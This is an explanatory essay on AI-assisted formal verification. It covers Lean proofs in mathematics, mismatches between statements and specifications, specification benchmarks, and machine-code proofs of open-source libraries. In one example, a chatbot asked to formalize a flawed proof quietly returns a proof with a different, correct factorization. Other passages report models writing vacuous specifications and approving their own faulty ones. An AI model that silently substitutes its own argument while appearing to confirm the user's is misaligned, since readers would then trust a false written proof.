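The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case, because it can be stated in one line using definitions from a widely used library. The classification of finite simple groups is less favorable. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The human proof is spread over thousands of pages of journal articles.

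The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Xena reports that the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they define the groups on the list, and most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. Comparator can't check them for us, because Lean's reference manual specifies that people must trust or manually check everything the recipient's copy of the statement imports, which here includes the 5,600 lines.

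Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning has some merit, though it may sound circular. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list. The statement that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it.

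The evidence is weaker against the opposite mistake, defining one of the infinite families too broadly. Every finite simple group would still be on the list, so the theorem would still be true and perhaps far easier to prove. Only reading the definitions, or proving a second theorem that every group on the list is simple, would expose the error.

An open problem has no known proof to give evidence that its formal statement is correct. Somebody has written a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous question in geometry. It depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and a mistake in those lines could go unnoticed until an AI found a suspiciously easy proof.

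Often the problem is simpler, and the code doesn't contain the theorem. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and later withdrew three, which had no Lean code, because of a sign error. Among the 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement.

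OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalizations were complete. He had no particular reason to expect the rest of the release to fail his tests, but in mid-November nobody had run them systematically. So a reader who assumed that Lean had confirmed a result labeled "with Lean code" would have been wrong about one time in eight.

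People can overstate their own results in the same way. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website's own 26 Lean files were checked against the four questions. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, and two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The sample is tiny, but it fits the pattern in OpenAI's release, where the known faults are also mismatches between prose and code.

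### Formal proofs that differ from the written ones

The Lean proof may differ from the written proof even when the two state the same theorem. An AI translating a written proof into Lean usually revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written argument is right.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a school-level example. The theorem is that

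p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are at least 0. This is wrong twice over. The factorization gives −1 at x = 0, where p is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. They asked for this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the right factorization, which is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Since a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least 0, the theorem follows. Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written one would have believed a false factorization.

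They found similar differences in a far more important proof. In September OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a long paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an equation involving a smooth function F. The paper's bound depends on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest result in the Lean code uses the first m + 5.

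The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it uses a different argument. Both versions break the functions into waves and add up an infinite series. In the paper, the terms of this series shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency. In the Lean proof, they shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative. This gives a weaker result, but the extra requirement seems harmless because F has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof still reaches its final theorem.

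Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem has still been proved. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes result is right, even though they find most of the written proof incomprehensible.

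So the disagreement is smaller than it may seem, because the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma but not to someone who only wants to know whether the equations allow fluids to behave this way. The bound with m + 4 derivatives may well be true, but this Lean theorem does not establish it, and anyone who cites the bound is relying on the written proof alone. The written paper therefore still needs ordinary peer review. Torres notes that the Riemann proof avoided this problem because it had no written version that could differ from the formal one.

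### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in general. They imagine a textbook that contains a polynomial p in the variables n, x₁, ..., x_k. The textbook defines m as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, ..., x_k. It then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that

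(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

This is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no m, so r doesn't exist and the remark refers to nothing. In one example, p is x₁ + x₂ − n, and the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. An AI can still write a translation that Lean accepts, because Mathlib treats the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. This makes r equal to 1 in Lean, and the remark becomes a true statement about a number that the textbook failed to define.

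Their theorem is that when k is at least 9, no procedure can determine for every polynomial whether r exists, even if it could consult an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The proof uses a result completed in 1970, that for any program one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. With a suitable p, the equation for a given n has no solution exactly when a particular program never stops on input n. Then r exists if the program fails to stop on at least one input. The device could check one input at a time, but if the program stops on every input, the search for one on which it doesn't stop would never end.

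A more complicated definition of m gives problems that stay unsolvable even with more powerful imaginary devices. The paper concludes, informally, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem is correct, but its precise version covers only translators that always output either a faithful translation or the verdict that the text can't be translated. It doesn't cover a translator that may answer "I can't tell," just as Rice's theorem doesn't cover a program checker that may answer "unknown." An occasional "I can't tell" seems a minor drawback if the translator never mistranslates.

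The translator also has to settle whether r exists before it translates the remark, and it isn't clear why it should have to. It could write "if r exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", though this may not be completely faithful because it leaves out the textbook's assumption that r exists. But an author who defines m as the smallest number of some kind should give the reader a reason to think there is one. The translator could define r so that Lean requires a proof that r exists, and report a gap if the textbook has none. That would probably be more useful to the author than a translation.

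Finally, the theorem is about all polynomials at once, and it doesn't show how often such ambiguities occur in real papers. The results from Meta and OpenAI are better evidence that translation is unreliable at present. In those cases the AI mostly failed at things a competent person can do.

### Whether a proof needs readers

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof doesn't produce belief by itself. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read its proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They objected to program verification because they thought proofs about programs would be too long and dull for anyone to examine this way, so such proofs would never deserve the confidence people have in a good theorem.

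The events of November 20 are hard to reconcile with that. The Lean and Mathlib communities had "full confidence" in the Riemann proof after one day, although nobody had read it in the sense De Millo, Lipton and Perlis meant. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written for human readers without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. By then, kernels had already accepted the proof Alpöge announced, which nobody could read.

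It seems that readers can now leave the proof to the computer, but they still have to check the statement and the definitions it uses. People trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function because experts have examined it and other mathematicians have proved things with it, which is very close to the process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Where that process hasn't taken place, as with the 5,600 lines on finite simple groups, the kernel's check gives less assurance.

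Their view is also more convincing on the question of what a proof is good for. Avigad and colleagues think the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem, and Buzzard is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof. They also report that the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a group of mathematicians' unfinished formalization about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The group tried to clean up the AI's code, found it more trouble than it was worth, and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

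Some mathematicians use the same tools on proofs that people can read. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he verifies his own papers with AI and gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model. He already understands the arguments and uses Lean to catch mistakes.

The explanation of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to be written after the proof itself. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on November 25 that the proof still lacked a complete human exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Several people had begun to work out the argument from the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and locates the difficulty in a single estimate about sums over prime numbers. Rubinstein has been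 writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI models. By November 22, his 265-page draft had reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which he had yet fully proved.

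## Whether a program's specification says what was wanted

Mathematicians can check a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis against definitions they have used for over a century. Most programs have no comparable standard for checking their specifications. Someone who wants a booking system describes it in a few sentences, and an AI agent may then write the specification as well as the code and the proof.

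No proof can fully establish that a specification says what was wanted, because a proof relates one formal text to another and a person's wishes aren't a formal text. Suppose a customer doubts that a specification S expresses her wishes. She could write them down precisely as a second specification, W, and a checker could confirm that S and W are equivalent. But she would then need to know whether W expresses her wishes. Comparing the two may still help, because W might be easier to read, or different people might have written S and W.

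### How specifications fail

Sometimes the specification is missing. Dafny will accept a function without a postcondition if it can prove properties such as termination. People may then call the program verified, although nobody has stated what it should compute.

A vacuous specification is one that wrong programs can meet as well as correct ones. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The AI-written specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

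A wrong specification excludes something people wanted. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 if the number isn't there. If the postcondition doesn't allow −1, a correct program would fail to verify, so somebody would probably notice. A faulty precondition is easier to miss. If it requires each number to be larger than the one before, a correct program still passes, but the proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers.

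The most drastic failure is an assumption that never holds. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) takes an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI translators handle false mathematical statements. One such statement was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). A translator wrote this in Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement covers no cases and can be proved in Lean. Similarly, if no input meets a program's precondition, the program satisfies its specification whatever its code does.

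### What "verified" meant in two systems

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, object to reporting only how many AI-written programs a verifier accepts. They distinguish three measures:

- whether the verifier accepts the program;
- whether at least one of its postconditions refers to a condition or function defined in a separate specification file;
- whether the specification captures what the user required.

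One example is a program that should return the maximum of a list, with a specification file that defines a condition called MaxCorrect. If the program has no postcondition, the verifier may accept it whatever number it returns, because nothing requires the result to satisfy MaxCorrect. A quick automatic search would show that the program never refers to MaxCorrect. Even if the program has MaxCorrect as its postcondition, the definition may be too weak. If any number from zero up satisfies MaxCorrect, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass both the verifier and the search. To find the fault, somebody would have to read the definition or test whether it accepts a wrong answer.

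They applied these measures to two systems. The first reproduces a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 small tasks in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that did not refer to the specification, and 1.9% had one that did. On two other sets of tasks, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs referred to the specification.

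Nobody had asked the model for postconditions, so this is less damning than it looks. The example in the method's prompt has none and instead lists expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues also caution that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is vacuous. A postcondition that the result equals 2x is meaningful without referring to anything, and a reference to a condition that is always true adds nothing. Most of the programs did their tasks, since 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the acceptance rate of 99.1% was nearly useless as evidence of that.

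The researchers built the second system themselves. It rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification, and it translates the verified Dafny code into Rust. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Faulty specifications are an obvious possible cause, but the researchers note that errors in the translation, the test software or the tests could also explain some failures.

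They then directly checked the specifications of 1,316 verified programs that had passed their tests. Only 41% of the programs had specifications that passed. It seems that a model often writes a correct program but gives it a specification that doesn't match the task.

### How well models write specifications

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them in one attempt. For 52.3% of the tasks, it wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong, and for 4.9% it wrote a valid proof.

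*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,006 harder problems from programming contests, with solutions in Rust. GPT-5.5 scored 97.5% on code, 57.2% on specifications and 13.8% on proofs. It successfully produced all three for only 6.8% of the problems.

The score for proofs is already out of date. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, restated the problems in Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved that all 1,007 programs in their version met their specifications. This took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. The gain isn't all due to a better model, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, whereas the Claude agents could use Lean's error messages to revise their work. But the agents didn't have to write the specifications themselves.

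Tools also seem to help models write specifications. Agarwal and colleagues let models consult a verifier while writing specifications for 581 contest problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right. The same model got 22.6% right without tools in VeriContest, although the problems and grading were different. Current models are newer and would probably do better.

Models can often solve a problem that they can't specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had a single right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The model had written correct Python code for 153 of them.

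A specification written for existing code can also repeat the code's mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications from a task description and a C program, without revealing whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make verification fail for a wrong program. Some wrong programs passed, either because the specification was too weak or because the model had copied the program's mistake into it. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this. So if an agent writes a program first and its specification afterward, a successful proof may show only that the program matches a specification with the same mistake.

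### "Provably correct" leftpad

People who know formal methods well can also prove less than users expect, even about tiny programs. Leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Hillel Wayne collects versions of it that have been proved correct in various languages. Luke Plant tested several of them in *breaking provably correct leftpad* by padding six inputs with hyphens to a length of ten.

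One input was "résumé", with each é made up of a plain e and a separate accent mark. Readers see six characters, so Plant expected four hyphens. The verified Java, Haskell and Lean versions added two, because they counted each accent as a separate character. An unverified Swift version written by ChatGPT got all six inputs right.

The verified versions differed from one another because their languages define "length" differently. Java counts a treble clef symbol as two characters, while Haskell and Lean count it as one. All the versions meet a specification with the same wording, that the length of the output is the larger of the requested length and the length of the input, but each proof used its own language's definition of length.

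Plant acknowledges limits to his test. The Rust version did worst, but it would have matched the Haskell and Lean versions if he had passed text to it differently. He also assumed that leftpad is meant to align text on a screen. Even the Swift version fails to do this for some invisible characters, and many emoji take up two columns in a font where every letter takes up one.

Computer Things gives two reasons why nobody proved the property Plant wanted. The property may be too hard to prove, since the core standard for Unicode, the system that assigns numbers to characters, is 1,243 pages long. It may also be too hard to express, because whether text looks aligned can depend on the font and operating system. Many users of leftpad have probably never considered how it should handle a separate accent mark, so they may not have a settled intention that a specification could state.

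### Ways of testing a specification

Testers can often run a specification like a program, giving it an input and an output to see whether it accepts the pair. It should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Xie and colleagues tested most of their postconditions this way, using about 2,600 wrong answers for a typical problem. Experts had already reviewed the specifications, but the tests found 60 that accepted wrong answers. One of these, for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted −9 and −8.

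About 15% of the postconditions couldn't be run, some because they made claims about infinitely many values. Testers can instead try to prove that a specification accepts each right answer, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) found that models often fail to find such proofs even when the specification is correct.

Tests also catch only the mistakes that their inputs expose. Wang, Jiang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications, and their tests missed 167. One of the missed changes deleted the condition that N is greater than 0. Every invalid input in the tests also broke some other condition, so the specification still rejected them all. Agarwal and colleagues found a good source of harder tests in contest "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. But someone has to know the correct answer for each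 test, and few business programs come with a thousand tests whose answers are known.

Another method is to introduce a bug on purpose and check whether the verifier still accepts the program. If the maximum program is changed to return 0 for every list and the verifier still accepts it, the specification is too weak. Software can make many such changes automatically, for instance by swapping one comparison for another.

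If the proof fails, however, the specification may still be too weak, because the loop invariants may no longer fit the damaged code even though the specification would allow what the code now does. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by running the damaged programs and testing the specification on the wrong answers they produce. Neither method helps when a specification describes the wrong task in full detail, because almost any change to the program would then break the proof.

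Authors can also check a specification by trying to prove consequences they expect it to have. A good specification for the maximum of a list requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it. If two numbers a and b both meet this specification, then a ≥ b because b is in the list, and b ≥ a because a is in the list, so a = b and the specification allows only one answer. This proof would fail for the weak version of MaxCorrect, which both 0 and 1 satisfy, and for a specification in VeriContest that allowed an empty answer even when the problem had a solution. But a specification can allow only one answer and still be wrong, as "the result is the first number in the list" would be here.

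Anything can be proved from an assumption that never holds, including what the author hoped to prove. The author should therefore first produce an example that meets the precondition. No such example exists if the precondition requires a natural number x with 3^x = 5. Wang, Jiang and colleagues used a verifier to look for preconditions that no input meets and postconditions that every output meets. They found such a fault in only 104 of 7,081 accepted programs. Their other checks raised doubts about more than half of the programs, although many of those doubts rested only on a failed proof attempt. Looking for these two faults is worthwhile because it takes so little effort, but most faulty specifications have other faults.

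If two authors write specifications separately, a verifier can try to prove them equivalent. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared AI-written specifications with a benchmark's own and found that the benchmark's were sometimes wrong. For finding the minimum of an array, the benchmark's specification didn't require the result to be in the array, while eleven specifications from five models did. When the researchers added this requirement to the benchmark's specification, ten of the eleven became provably equivalent to it. They used patterns like this one to select 61 of the 762 benchmark specifications for review, and the reviewers found likely defects in 36.

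A proof of equivalence can fail even when nothing is wrong, since the verifier may be too weak or one author may have deliberately written a looser specification. The method also misses any misunderstanding that the authors share. All the leftpad authors used their language's notion of length, so comparing their specifications on paper would not have revealed that misunderstanding.

Finally, software can restate the specification in plain language and ask the user whether it is right. The user may be unable to read Lean or Verus but knows better than anyone else what the program is for. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean and back into ordinary language, gives some evidence of how accurate such restatements are. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. The translation back contributed to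 only 4 of the 40 failures. The translation into Lean was at fault more often, and in 12 cases it had corrected the student's mistake because Lean wouldn't otherwise accept the step.

The restatement may therefore be fairly reliable. A bigger problem is that a reader can approve a sentence without noticing what it doesn't specify. Nearly everyone who uses leftpad, for example, would have accepted "The output has the requested length." Asking a model to judge in the user's place is riskier. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex review its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191.

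### Whether specifying is now the harder part

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models of the software. Their example is a queue that several processes use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether to allow for the computer running out of memory, and which operations happen as a single step. A valid proof can't make up for a bad decision about any of these.

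The opposing view is that many programs have a short specification, or an obvious slow version that can serve as one, as de Moura suggested. One contest problem that Serbanuta and colleagues worked on was to reverse the digits of a number, returning 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The program has to guard against overflow at every step, but the specification is a simple function that reverses the digits using whole numbers of any size. Anyone can try this function on a few numbers, and it remains valid however often somebody rewrites the program for speed.

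The length of a specification depends on the task. In VERINA the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9. In VeriContest the medians are 26 and 33. Some of those 26 lines only give the allowed range of the inputs, but reading the specification may still not be much easier than reading the program. When a slow reference program serves as the specification, it allows only one answer, even if the task has several acceptable ones, such as two equally short routes.

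The two views seem to fit different kinds of software. Someone who wants a faster version of an existing program, or an implementation of a published standard, already has most of a specification. The main obstacle for these projects was proving the code correct, and much of that difficulty is gone. A new product has no existing program or standard to follow, and its owners may not yet know how it should behave in unusual cases. Even for contest problems, which come with careful descriptions, the best model in either of the 2026 benchmarks got more than a fifth of the specifications wrong. Serbanuta and colleagues don't know how well their success will carry over to their customers' code, whose specifications somebody has to write from scratch.

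People can prove something useful about a program that they can't fully specify. A company may be unable to define everything its booking system should do, but it can require that no two customers ever get the same seat. That requirement takes only a few lines to write, and the customers could confirm that they want it.

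## Software proved correct with AI, and what the proofs leave out

The proof that a short loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n treated them as whole numbers with no size limit. An ordinary Java integer is a signed 32-bit number, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The largest n whose sum fits is 65,535, which gives 2,147,450,880. For n = 65,536, the correct sum is 2,147,516,416, but a Java version of the loop overflows and returns −2,147,450,880.

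The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes a machine whose numbers can grow without limit. Every proof about a program assumes some mathematical description of the computer, called a machine model. Premise 4, that what runs behaves as the proof assumes, is true only if this model fits the real computer. Here, requiring n to be at most 65,535 solves the problem, as an extra precondition did in the Verus version of the loop. But real programs also depend on memory, an operating system and a processor, and every model of these leaves something out.

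### Whether a proof can be about a physical computer

The philosopher James Fetzer thought this gap made the whole idea of program verification misleading. His article *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) argued roughly as follows:

1. A mathematical proof can establish facts only about abstract things, such as algorithms and idealized machines.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process.
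3. People can learn how a physical process behaves only by observing it, and observation never makes a prediction certain.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a computer will do when it runs a program.

Fetzer accepted proofs about abstract machines but objected to treating them as guarantees about real ones. He wrote that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

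Ten computer scientists replied in a letter calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They thought he was attacking a claim that nobody in the field had made, since everyone knew hardware could fail. The logician Jon Barwise compared program verification to the rest of applied mathematics, where proofs are always about models. An engineer's calculation that a bridge can carry 40 tons is a proof about idealized steel, but people still rely on it when they drive across the bridge.

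In the 1980s, British defense researchers designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised it as formally proved correct. Avra Cohn, who worked on the proof, pointed out that it compared two descriptions of the chip and could not cover the physical chip. In 1991, a company that had licensed VIPER sued the Ministry of Defence over the ministry's description of the proof, but the company went out of business before the case came to court.

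Fetzer's conclusion seems right, but it undermines proofs less than it appears to. Premise 4 is an empirical claim, so nobody can be certain of it. But computers all over the world test the assumption that a processor adds two numbers properly, billions of times a second, and every proof about that processor relies on the same assumption. A proof lets people use this well-tested behavior to predict what a new program will do on an unusual input that nobody may ever have tried, which is a large gain even without certainty. How large depends on how often the assumptions turn out to be false, and researchers have some evidence about that from programs they proved correct by hand.

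### The record of seL4 and CompCert

seL4, the operating system core that took 20 person-years to prove correct, hands out memory and passes messages between programs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the proof in 2009 that its C code does only what a simpler specification allows. Of the 20 person-years, about 11 went into the proof itself and the rest into tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2. The project found 160 bugs in the C code, and testing and early use had turned up just 16 of them.

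Klein and colleagues listed what they assumed was correct: the C compiler, the hardware, the handling of the processor's caches, about 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the compiler from this list by checking that the machine code from a standard compiler matched the C code.

CompCert takes a different approach to the same problem: it is a C compiler with its own proof of correctness. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. Its theorem is that if the C program has a well-defined meaning, the machine code does what the C program does. Xavier Leroy estimated in 2009 that the work took about three person-years, and according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times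 as long as the compiler.

Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert and other C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs and found faults in every compiler they tried, including CompCert.

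The faults found in the C compiler CompCert lay outside its proof. Some were in the code that translated C into the simpler language where the proof began. Two others came from the model of the processor. For example, a PowerPC instruction for reserving memory stores the amount in 16 bits, so it can't go below −32,768, but the model set no limit and CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432. In the parts that the proof covered, Yang and colleagues found none of the optimization bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested, although they spent about six years of processor time looking.

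A later study found much the same pattern. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate data across several machines. The researchers who built them had proved the core of each one correct. By reading and testing the code, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

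- Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the disk, the network and the operating system.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools.

They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs were about. One of the eleven could destroy a server's data, because the unverified code overwrote the old copy on disk before the new one was safely stored, so a crash in between could lose both. They then wrote a tool to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testers of a program with a proof should probably spend most of their time on this boundary.

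### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

For years few teams had the resources for such work. Gavran (2026) recalls in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that engineers long considered verification useful in very niche cases at best. Then in October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

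Libraries in OSS-Fuzz come with fuzz targets, which are small programs that accept any string of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. A test passes if the target exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications by requiring the target to pass on every input, not just the ones tested. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states that the guarantee covers 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them.

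Using the fuzz targets was a sensible way to avoid the problem with AI-written specifications. The targets existed before anyone planned any proofs about them, so nobody could have written them to make the proofs easy.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site OpenNET, a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The whole project took a few weeks. At seL4's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, people would have needed 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the gain, since AI-written proofs tend to be much longer than necessary, and never crashing is a far weaker property than meeting a full specification. Even so, hardly anyone would have paid people to prove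 that 123 libraries never crash.

OpenNET reports that the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its reserved memory. Claude wrote patches. No valid proof can show that a program with such a bug never crashes, so any proof for these libraries has to be about the patched version, and the proof doesn't protect people who haven't installed the patch. Anthropic has published its proofs for the targets that needed no changes and the specifications that Claude couldn't prove.

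### What the guarantee for the libraries excludes

A fuzz target usually calls only some of a library's functions, so the guarantee covers only the code those calls can reach. It also doesn't cover wrong answers unless an assertion checks for them. For example, an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof based on fuzz targets will mostly miss these bugs, as fuzzing does, because nobody has written the rules down.

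The machine model is also narrow. Each program has a single thread, a fixed memory budget and no separately loaded libraries, and runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the standard C library (usually glibc) separately. OpenNET lists multithreading, separately loaded libraries and incorrect hardware behavior among the remaining risks.

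So hardly anyone runs the exact programs that the proofs are about. The proofs are still good evidence for someone with a laptop, because most memory errors are in the source code and would show up on any processor. But some depend on the processor. In C on Linux, a single byte with the value 200 is normally read as 200 on RISC-V and as −56 on x86, because the two platforms treat signs differently. A program that uses the byte as a position in a table of 256 entries works on RISC-V, but on x86 it reads memory from before the start of the table.

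In the same project, Claude also proved some things about the answers programs give. It showed that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it behaves like CPython, the standard interpreter. That proof relies on a mathematical description of CPython, which could be wrong. The proof could not check the description against CPython itself, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining differences, about 850 at that rate, were known edge cases.

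### Why people prove things about machine code

If Anthropic and Theorem had written their proofs about the C source code, anyone relying on the proofs would have had to trust the compiler. Yang and colleagues found hundreds of compiler bugs, which is a reason not to trust it.

A proof about machine code starts from the finished file instead. The machine model describes the computer's state, meaning the contents of its memory and registers (the processor's small stores), and how each instruction changes that state. The theorem is that, with this exact file in memory, following the instructions one at a time never leads to a crash for any permitted input. The proof doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct, because any compiler mistake that could cause a crash is in the file and will make the proof fail.

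This is also a defense against Thompson's compiler attack, but only if the specification is strong enough. A login program that accepts a secret password doesn't crash, so it would pass a check based on fuzz targets.

People have to trust models of the processor and of Linux instead of the compiler. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) acknowledges that this approach doesn't need a separate model for each programming language, but thinks it solves a small part of the problem, because both models are large and need testing themselves. He may be underrating the benefit. A compiler changes with every release, whereas the meaning of a processor's instructions stays nearly fixed for decades, and anyone can test a model of it by running the same instructions on a real chip.

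x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V ones. On October 30 the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 program on Linux that includes glibc. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that the project began in mid-September and combined AI models with expert guidance.

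Much of the difficulty came from code that programmers never see. Anthropic's proofs used musl, a smaller library than glibc. Before an ordinary C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl on RISC-V. Glibc also chooses versions of its routines to suit the processor. On the machine Zellic used, its routine for comparing two texts has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl's RISC-V version.

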